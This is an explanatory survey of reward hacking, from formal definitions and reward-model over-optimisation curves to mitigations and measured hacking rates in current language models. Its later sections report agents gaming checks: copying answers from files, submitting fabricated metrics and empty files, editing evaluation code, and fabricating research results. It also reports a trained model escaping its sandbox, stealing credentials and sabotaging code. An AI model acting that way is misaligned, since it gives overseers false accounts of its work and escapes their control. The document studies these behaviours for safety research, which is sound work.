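Training optimised the score, the *proxy reward*, but the developers cared about finishing the race, the *true reward*. A mismatch between the two is *reward misspecification*. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy without doing what the designers intended. A reward can be misspecified without any hacking, for instance if the agent never finds the loop.

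The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording of *Goodhart's law* is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A university's rejection rate, for example, is a reasonable sign of how selective it is until the university starts rejecting its best applicants to raise the figure.

### Policies in the wrong order

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward.

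In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable if the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but is worth less to the owner (1 versus 2).

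A proxy that ignores small differences in value can be safe or unsafe, depending on the numbers. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of 1 point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy gives 2 points for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, but only 1 point for cleaning the kitchen.

Even the safe proxies become hackable if the robot can act at random. For example, when the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, a robot that cleans just the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward.

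A pair of rewards is hackable if one policy can beat another on the first reward and lose to it on the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that in every environment, when all policies that may act at random are allowed, a pair is unhackable only if one reward gives every policy the same score or both rank all policies identically. Suppose a proxy and the true reward agree on the best and worst policies, and rescale both so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. If some policy scores 0.4 on the proxy and 0.6 on the true reward, then a coin flip between the best and worst policies, which scores 0.5 on both, beats it on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward. To rule this out, every policy must have the same score on both scales, which makes the rankings identical.

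This argument works only for an agent that flips the coin once and sticks with the result. Skalse and colleagues use a different proof for agents that choose afresh at each step. They also show that it doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues stated that an unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists, provided at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each one takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. A list of only two policies always fails this condition, because two points always lie on a line. If the true reward ranks one of the two higher, any proxy that distinguishes them either gives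 the same ranking or reverses it.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a pair counts as hackable even if the only problem is an excellent policy with a low proxy score. Optimising the proxy is very unlikely to produce such a policy, just as an agent, in their example, is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy also makes hacking possible but not certain, because training may never reach the bad policy.

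### When a useful correlation breaks down

Designers choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases another definition of reward hacking on this. The definition starts from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy then gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

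In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars shared the road with human drivers. The true reward was based on total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. With human-like driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the trained cars learned to block the on-ramps to a highway. Average speed rose because traffic on the highway moved freely, while the drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

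This definition excludes some cases that the earlier one includes, such as an agent trained on the exact negative of the true reward. The two rewards are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but Laidlaw and colleagues wouldn't call the negative reward a proxy. Their definition also has a clear threshold, the base policy, which a developer could always have kept. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gets a similar threshold from the stricter definition by applying it to only the reference policy and the optimised one.

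The threshold makes whether a model counts as reward hacking depend on how good its base policy is. Suppose a coding model solves 50% of problems before training, and after training it solves 60% and fakes the rest. If the true reward counts solved problems, the model has improved on its base policy, so Laidlaw and colleagues' definition doesn't count the faking as reward hacking, although most people would.

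### Over-optimisation curves

To measure how far a proxy can be trusted, researchers need to know the true reward, but asking people to judge every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

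They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the one it started from. Two formulas fitted the gold score, where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the proxy:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

At first the a term dominates and the gold score rises. As d grows, the b term outweighs any further gains and the gold score falls, even though the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b.

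In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table shows the best-of-n curve with the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the peak is at a d of about 4.5, or a KL divergence of about 20. The formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but Gao and colleagues found that the alternatives fitted worse.

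Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models gave better results, and a and b changed smoothly with the proxy's size, except that in reinforcement learning the same value of a could be used for every size. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't change the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

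Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score. When they compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. So a KL divergence of 10 doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under every method.

### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy can explain why the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy, but not why it falls. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise follow bell curves with equal variance. Answers that score 2 points above average on the proxy are then, on average, 1 point better in true reward, because half of the difference is luck. If the noise has three times the variance of the true reward, they are only 0.5 points better. More noise shrinks the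 gain but never makes it negative. Gao and colleagues conclude that their reward models must have had another kind of error.

One likely cause is that the reward model's errors grow as answers become less like its training data. For example, if the labelled answers run from 50 to 300 words and the longer ones are usually more complete, the model may learn to score longer answers higher. The score is a fair guide to quality in that range, but a policy that learns to write 2,000 words gets a very high score for an answer that people would find tedious.

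Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured this directly on a summarisation task. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's accuracy in judging the policy's own answers fell towards 50%, no better than guessing. The gold score peaked at a KL divergence of around 100 and then fell, so the rise and fall also appears with newer models and a different training algorithm.

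These experiments measure the disagreement between a proxy reward model and a gold model that is only a substitute for human judgement. Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar setup and found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could also hack their large "true" reward model. Errors that the gold and proxy models share don't show up in the curves, so the real peak may come earlier than the measured one.

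### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The best of n random draws from a bell curve is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and selecting it gives a KL divergence, K, of roughly log n from the original distribution. The gain therefore grows roughly with the square root of K, which matches the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves.

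The limit from M has a similar explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in Aouad and colleagues' model they provide no information about any other answer. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the compared answers that suit the prompt. With 1,000 such answers, the limit is √(2 log 1,000), or about 3.7 standard deviations. With 10,000 it is 4.3, and doubling the 3.7 limit would take a trillion answers.

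The formula also suggests stopping once the KL divergence reaches a limit that grows with the logarithm of M. A developer with 100 times as many comparisons should raise that limit by only about 4.6.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the results and did better than the alternatives they tried. However, they optimised with best-of-n sampling and by shifting probability towards high-scoring answers, rather than with full reinforcement learning. The model behind the formula is also pessimistic in one respect, because real reward models learn something about answers that nobody compared.

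Aouad and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues, which found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences. Over-optimisation can therefore still happen without a separate reward model, as in direct preference optimisation.

### Sudden failures in more capable agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes experiments in four environments built with misspecified rewards. The agents were made more capable in several ways, including larger networks, longer training, finer control over actions and less noisy observations. More capable agents often got a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed in kind once its capability passed a threshold, and the true reward dropped sharply. A developer would find such a drop harder to anticipate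 than a decline that follows a smooth curve.

A threshold makes sense if the hack is a separate strategy that an agent either can or can't carry out. A self-driving car with coarse controls might be unable to stop precisely enough to block an on-ramp, so its attempts to raise average speed would produce ordinary good driving. With finer controls, it could block the ramp. Tests on the car with coarse controls would not reveal the problem.

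Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is reassuring, but the experiment covered only two policy sizes and single answers to prompts, so it is weak evidence about agents that can discover new strategies over many steps. Skalse and colleagues mention such an agent, a simulated running robot that discovered cartwheeling under a better optimiser and went so fast that it broke the simulator.

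Pan and colleagues suggest monitoring for policies that behave unusually, and they offer some basic detectors. This approach requires a trusted policy for comparison.

### Rare errors that a KL penalty misses

The KL penalty is meant to limit reward hacking by keeping the policy near the reference model. Gao and colleagues found that it helped little more than stopping training earlier would have. At a given KL divergence, the penalty increased the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

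The penalty can also fail in principle. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), whether it fails depends on how common very large errors are in the reward. An error distribution is *light-tailed* if large errors become rare very quickly, as in a bell curve. It is *heavy-tailed* if they become rare more slowly, so that enormous errors are unusual but can realistically occur.

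Suppose an answer's score has a 1/t² chance of being too high by more than t. A policy can copy the reference model almost all the time and occasionally give one of these overrated answers. The table shows what happens as these answers become more overrated and the policy gives them less often. The last column gives the KL divergence if the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

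| Size of error (t) | How often the policy uses it | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | at least 10 | 0.60 | about 500 |
| 10,000 | 1% | at least 100 | 0.13 | about 500,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | at least 1,000 | 0.02 | about 500 million |

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error in the proxy reward has a heavy tail, some policies can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while their KL divergence from the base model shrinks towards zero. If the overrated answers are no better than the others, these policies are no more useful than the base model. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this because it depends on the logarithm of how rare an answer is, which grows much more slowly than the error.

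"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that when the error in the reward has light tails, the best policies become more useful without limit as the KL penalty gets weaker. Its search for extreme scores in existing reward models gave results consistent with light tails. But heavy tails are common in real-world quantities, so the paper warns that future sources of reward could have them.

The falling gold scores are consistent with the light-tailed result. Gold scores can fall without any enormous errors if the proxy is moderately and consistently wrong about a certain kind of answer, such as a very long one. Enormous errors are an additional risk, so ruling them out doesn't make a reward model safe to optimise. Capping the score would limit how much a policy could gain from one rare, enormous error, but not from a moderate error that it can repeat in every answer.

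### Penalising unfamiliar situations

KL penalties usually compare the probabilities of actions, so they can miss reward hacking in tasks with many steps. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of diabetes care, the proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the small differences add up and push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

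Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare *occupancy*, the share of time a policy spends in each state or on each combination of state and action. They also replace the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. To calculate it, we divide the new policy's share by the base policy's share, average this ratio over the new policy's behaviour and subtract 1.

The χ² divergence is much more sensitive than the KL divergence to states the base policy rarely visits. Suppose the new policy spends 10% of its time in a state where the base policy spends 1%. The KL divergence is 0.14 and the χ² divergence is 0.82. If the base policy spends only 0.01% of its time there, the KL divergence rises to 0.60 and the χ² divergence to about 100. In the last row of the heavy-tail table, the KL divergence is 0.02, but the square root of the χ² divergence is about 1,000.

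The square root is the relevant quantity in their main theorem. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and we measure gains in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and the χ² divergence is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the divergence is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.25, so the theorem no longer rules out harm. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on action probabilities can't give this kind of guarantee in general.

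They tested the penalties in five environments. One was a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes but can also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the true reward (higher is better).

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
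| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty makes the biggest difference in the glucose task, where the KL penalty on actions failed to improve on the base policy. It hardly matters for the language model, because each answer is a single step, so occupancy is the same as action probability. In the pandemic simulation, all the penalised policies performed far worse than the one trained on the true reward. Staying close to the base policy prevented a disaster but also ruled out most of the possible improvement.

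The method assumes that the proxy works well under the base policy, and that the base policy at least sometimes visits every situation the new policy will reach. The right penalty strength also depends on r, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues reported each method at the strength that gave the best true reward, so a developer who has to guess the strength would probably get worse results.

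### Disagreement as a warning

Another approach is to train several reward models and trust a score less when they disagree. Suppose three models score one answer 5, 4 and 1, and another 3, 3 and 3. The first has the higher average, but a cautious developer who judges each answer by its lowest score would choose the second.

According to Ono and colleagues, a 2024 study by Coste and colleagues found that such ensembles reduced reward hacking in Gao and colleagues' setup. Another 2024 study, by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that policies could still exploit errors shared by all the models. The method relies on the models making different mistakes. If they all learned from comparisons in which people chose longer answers, they will probably all overrate length, and comparing their scores won't reveal the error.

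Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, has the agent discount an action's value when several networks' estimates of that value differ widely or when the people rating the action disagree strongly. In grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%.

Singha explicitly assumes that the average error in the reward is no larger than some increasing function of the measured disagreement, which excludes errors that everyone makes confidently. The experiments used three simulated raters, and the assumption is much easier to satisfy in a simulation than with people, who may all believe the same persuasive falsehood.

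### Changing the policy update

A wrong score does the most damage when it gives a bad answer a positive advantage, because training then reinforces that answer. Ono and colleagues assume that reward hacking often comes from advantages with the wrong sign, and they reduce the influence of answers whose advantage could easily change sign.

They measure this with a radius Δ, the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would flip the sign:

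Δ = size of the advantage / distance of the answer's internal summary from the group average

An answer's internal summary is the list of numbers that the final layer turns into a score. The update multiplies the answer's advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how cautious to be. The radius Δ is the size of the advantage divided by the distance between the answer's summary and the group average. Suppose two answers are both at a distance of 2, and ε is 0.1. An advantage of 0.6 has a radius of 0.3 and is multiplied by about 0.67. An advantage of 0.1 has a radius of 0.05 and is multiplied by −1, so the update treats a slightly good score as a slightly bad one.

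The table shows how often a gold model rated each policy's answers above reference answers written by people. "Ordinary" training is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and the ensemble consists of three smaller reward models.

| Task and policy | Before RL | Ordinary | Ensemble | Sign weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
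| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

On the instruction-following tasks, ordinary training made both models worse, while training with sign weighting improved them. Sign weighting helped most with small reward models and little preference data. It made no real difference to summaries by the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, where behaviour-supported policy optimisation did better, with 78.3%. The ensemble did worse than ordinary training on all the summary tasks, although its members were smaller than the single reward model.

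Sign weighting doesn't replace the KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues made that penalty very weak, the gold score collapsed with or without sign weighting. Their method also can't detect the reward model's confident errors, because a large advantage with the wrong sign can have a large radius and keep nearly all its weight. They also chose each method's settings using the gold model, which a developer wouldn't have.

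*Gradient regularisation* instead adds a penalty on the size of the gradient, which steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when their weights change slightly. This helps if a reward model's errors tend to form narrow peaks while real improvements cover broader areas. The 2026 paper on gradient regularisation mentioned in the previous section argues that the method reduces reward hacking. However, a reward model's consistent preference for long answers would be a broad error, and policies that exploit it could still lie in a flat region of high reward.

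### Removing the features behind a hack

The methods above don't identify what the policy is exploiting. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to find it by comparing a model's answers before and after RLHF. They train a new reward network to pick out the RLHF-trained model's answer when it is mixed with several from the model before RLHF. The network's score then approximates whatever RLHF rewarded, even if the original reward model is no longer available.

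Next, Beigi and colleagues use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time. Each feature adds to or subtracts from the score, so a researcher can see, for example, how much of the score comes from length. They flag a feature if it raises the score on known examples of hacking and its average contribution on those examples is more than two standard deviations above normal. They can then retrain the model without the flagged features, or with a penalty on them.

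They tested this on long-windedness, excessive refusals and an artificial case of over-optimisation. The flagged features identified hacked answers with over 90% precision, and retraining reduced the hacking while keeping the model's other abilities within 3% of their original level. But the method requires a set of answers that someone has already recognised as hacked, so it could remove a known habit of padding answers but not the effects of an error that the policy had found and no one had noticed.

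## Reward hacking in current language models

When a program can check the result, a developer can use that check as the reward instead of a reward model, and so avoid the reward model's errors. Length and flattery don't affect a unit test, which returns the same result for the same program every time. But a test checks only what someone wrote into it. Suppose a sorting function has to pass two tests, one with the list 3, 1, 2 and one with the list 5, 4. A general sorting routine passes both and earns a reward of 1, and so does a function that recognises the two lists and returns stored answers.

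Checkers therefore remove the errors that come from people's mistaken or conflicting judgements, but an answer can still pass the check without doing the task. When a reward model overrates a bad answer, a very good answer may still score higher. But a pass-or-fail checker gives full marks to any wrong answer it accepts, so no correct answer can score higher.

### Ways to pass a check without doing the task

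Researchers call the stored-answer trick *special-casing*. Agents that can read files and run commands have more ways to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. One task, finding certain ID numbers in a 50-megabyte log, takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 did it in two by listing the files in its folder and copying the answers from one that already contained them. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. It read the script that checked submissions, which looked only for three numbers and a model file, and handed in made-up numbers and an empty file. Some agents edited the code that measured their performance, which is reward tampering.

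When a language model checks an answer, the right wording can be enough to pass. A medical answer might satisfy the criterion "warns about danger signs" by telling the patient to watch for danger signs without naming any. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites work in which language-model judges accepted stray symbols or a stock opening, such as the start of a line of reasoning.

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model that writes critiques and gave it a bonus when its critique resembled a human one. They first measured resemblance by *recall*, the share of the human's points that also appeared in the model's critique. Extra points can never lower recall, so the model learned to write far too many. Its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

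Wang and colleagues switched to the *F1 score*, which also depends on what share of the model's points match the human's. If the human made two points and the model lists 20 that include both, recall is 100% but only 10% of the model's points match, so the F1 score is 0.18 out of 1. In longer runs the model got around this measure too, by repeating the same critique. The bonus rose while the verdicts became less accurate. They then instructed the language model that measured the resemblance to check for repetition first. They give no figures for these episodes.

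Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a similar problem with a reward for honesty. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview learned to pile up caveats during training in February 2026 because they raised its score. Anthropic returned to a copy of the model from three days earlier and changed the training environment, which consists of the task and its files, tools and grader.

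### Rates in training, in tests and in ordinary use

Developers rarely publish how often their models hack during training. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month and reviewed them. More than 10% had a problem, which could be reward hacking, a broken task or a wrong setting, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026). This figure counts faulty environments rather than hacked answers, and a model might never find the flaw in one environment but exploit another on every attempt. Xataka adds that human reviewers had dismissed some real problems as false alarms.

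Tests of finished models do give percentages of runs, but these depend heavily on the tasks. Some tests use tasks that nobody can complete honestly, for instance because the unit tests contradict the instructions. An honest agent has to report failure. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report published with a model), lists these hacking rates:

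| Impossible task | Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Warning against hacks | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen | No warning | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's screen | Warning against hacks | 31.6% | 3.8% |

*BAITBENCH* (2026) instead plants a known shortcut in machine-learning tasks. Seven recent agents exploited it in 57.1% of runs, often submitting results they had recognised as invalid. The benchmark's developers call this a lower bound on how often agents will take such shortcuts when available. The figure doesn't measure how often real tasks contain a shortcut. If 5% of them did and agents took it 57% of the time, they would hack in about 3% of tasks.

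Thaman's benchmark comes closer to measuring that. Every task has an honest solution. He added no deliberate weaknesses, but he left test files and other revealing material where agents could read them, as many public benchmarks do. Each task also has a hard version with more data, tighter limits and the same shortcuts. The table shows five of the 13 models, all from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Hacking rate, standard tasks | Hacking rate, hard tasks |
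|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose on the hard tasks for every model, which suggests that a shortcut becomes more attractive when honest work takes longer. A low rate on easy tasks may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on harder ones.

A program identified hacks from the record of each run, such as which files the agent read or changed. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and disagreed with three of the flags. He found no missed hacks among 50 unflagged runs. Still, small differences between models mean little. Some published rates also look too precise for the sample size. DeepSeek-V3 has a published rate of 0.4% on one group of tasks, but ten instances of six steps each give only 60 results, so a single hack would make the rate 1.7%.

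Hacking can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

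| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for an estimate this high. Counting those runs as failures could underrate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. METR says it detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent program, but it gives no percentage. It also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects the rate.

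The evidence from ordinary use consists of incidents. In its system card for GPT-5.6, as quoted by Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". OpenAI also told METR about incidents from its internal use of the model. Neither account gives the number of tasks the model did without incident, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Rates from tests are a poor substitute, because users' requests seldom come with a hidden answer file or an impossible unit test, and users don't check every result.

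### What makes a hack spread during training

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning amplifies hacks or only preserves those the original model already had. Li and colleagues cite evidence for both views. In one study, a trained model's wrong programs seem to have been ones it already wrote before training. In another, a trace of contaminated data was enough for training to make hacking a much larger problem.

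The exact solution for training with a KL penalty supports the first view, because answers with the same reward keep the same proportions relative to each other. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10% of the time, and rejected answers otherwise. With a very weak penalty, the rejected answers disappear and the other two rise to 80% and 20%. The accepted wrong answer becomes twice as common but still makes up a fifth of accepted answers.

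Real training takes many small steps, and all prompts share the same weights, so an update on one prompt affects the answers to others. To study this, Li and colleagues trained a tiny network with about 100,000 weights to multiply digits from 2 to 9. There are 64 such problems and 100 possible two-digit answers, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from 1 to all 64, while keeping the number of checker errors constant.

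Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the average share rose to 16.0%, and true accuracy reached 84.0%.

The baseline explains the difference. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer 37 equally often on every problem, and half of all its answers pass. With a baseline of 0.5, the answer 37 has an advantage of +0.5 on a problem that accepts it and −0.5 on one that rejects it. If one problem in 64 accepts it, the average is −0.48, and if they all do, it is +0.5. If every problem affects the shared weights equally, the average push on a wrong answer is

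share of problems that accept it − share of all answers that pass

A wrong answer that passes on 60% of problems gets a push of +0.1 when half of all answers pass, but −0.2 once 80% pass. Training can therefore amplify a hack early on and suppress it later. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own weights, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer made almost no difference.

The formula doesn't predict whether a particular hack will end up more common than it was at the start, partly because the right answer gains probability too. In the ten runs where all the problems shared one wrong answer, its final share ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%, slightly below the starting point. With a learning rate three times as high, the share grew in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. At the two highest learning rates, even a wrong answer accepted on only one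 problem became more common, and accuracy on those problems collapsed. But at every learning rate where training worked, widely shared wrong answers did better than isolated ones.

If large models behave similarly, a trick that works in many coding environments, such as making the test program exit early and report success, should spread more easily than one that works in only one. This is a large extrapolation from results on multiplication.

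Thaman compares two full-sized models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from worked examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone. Their hacking rates were 0.6% and 13.9% respectively, and the gap appeared in all four groups of tasks. Among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, those trained more heavily to reason by reinforcement learning also had higher rates. This fits the view that training amplifies hacks, but the two DeepSeek models' entire later training differed, so Thaman doesn't claim to have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning.

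### Whether rewarded hacking changes other behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour sometimes has much broader effects. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 study of *emergent misalignment* in which a model trained to write insecure code began to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to hacks that are harmless in themselves. The prompts describe a flawed method of grading the answer. For example, a thank-you note might earn points for each phrase like "grateful", so a model can hack the grading by repeating such phrases. According to Thaman's summary, models fine-tuned on a large set of these hacks hacked in new settings, and in some cases behaved harmfully in ways unrelated to grading. These models learned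 by copying examples, so the effects could differ in reinforcement learning, where a model has to find the hacks itself and mixes them with honest work.

MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking at Anthropic, using coding environments from the company's own training. They first taught a pretrained model about possible hacks, through synthetic documents or a prompt, and then trained it by reinforcement learning. The model learned to hack, as they expected. It also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code, including the code for the study itself. Ordinary RLHF with chat prompts then made it behave well in tests that resembled chats. Because the researchers had told the model about the hacks, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover them unaided.

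A larger experiment found a narrower effect. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that Anthropic knew to be hackable. In simulations, this model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, broke out of its isolated test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. But Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved in tests without a clear grader or a rewarded way to misbehave. Astral Codex Ten points out that it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the prompt said that someone would grade the answer and a grader was visible.

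Standard safety tests would therefore miss most of the bad behavior, but any task with a visible score could trigger it. Hacker-Opus trained on environments chosen for their flaws, so the effect is probably larger than in a normal run, where most environments are sound. According to Xataka, Anthropic's production models didn't behave this way in the same simulations.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a model taught good principles beforehand would keep to them when rewarded for breaking them. They wrote a constitution for gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, with five rules, including "Never Game an Evaluation" and "Avoid Harm". The model learned the rules from synthetic documents, example answers that followed them, and reinforcement learning with a language-model judge. The researchers then trained it on rewards that favoured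 breaking the rules.

In one experiment, the researchers trained models in coding environments that were open to hacking. On impossible coding tasks, the original gpt-oss-20b hacked 3% of the time before this training and 38% after it. The models with a constitution also learned to hack, and adding the constitution judge's reward during the training didn't reduce their hacking. They still hacked less than the original model on the *School of Reward Hacks* tasks. The effect on the original model was also fairly narrow, since its hacking rose only slightly on those tasks and on a second set of impossible coding tasks.

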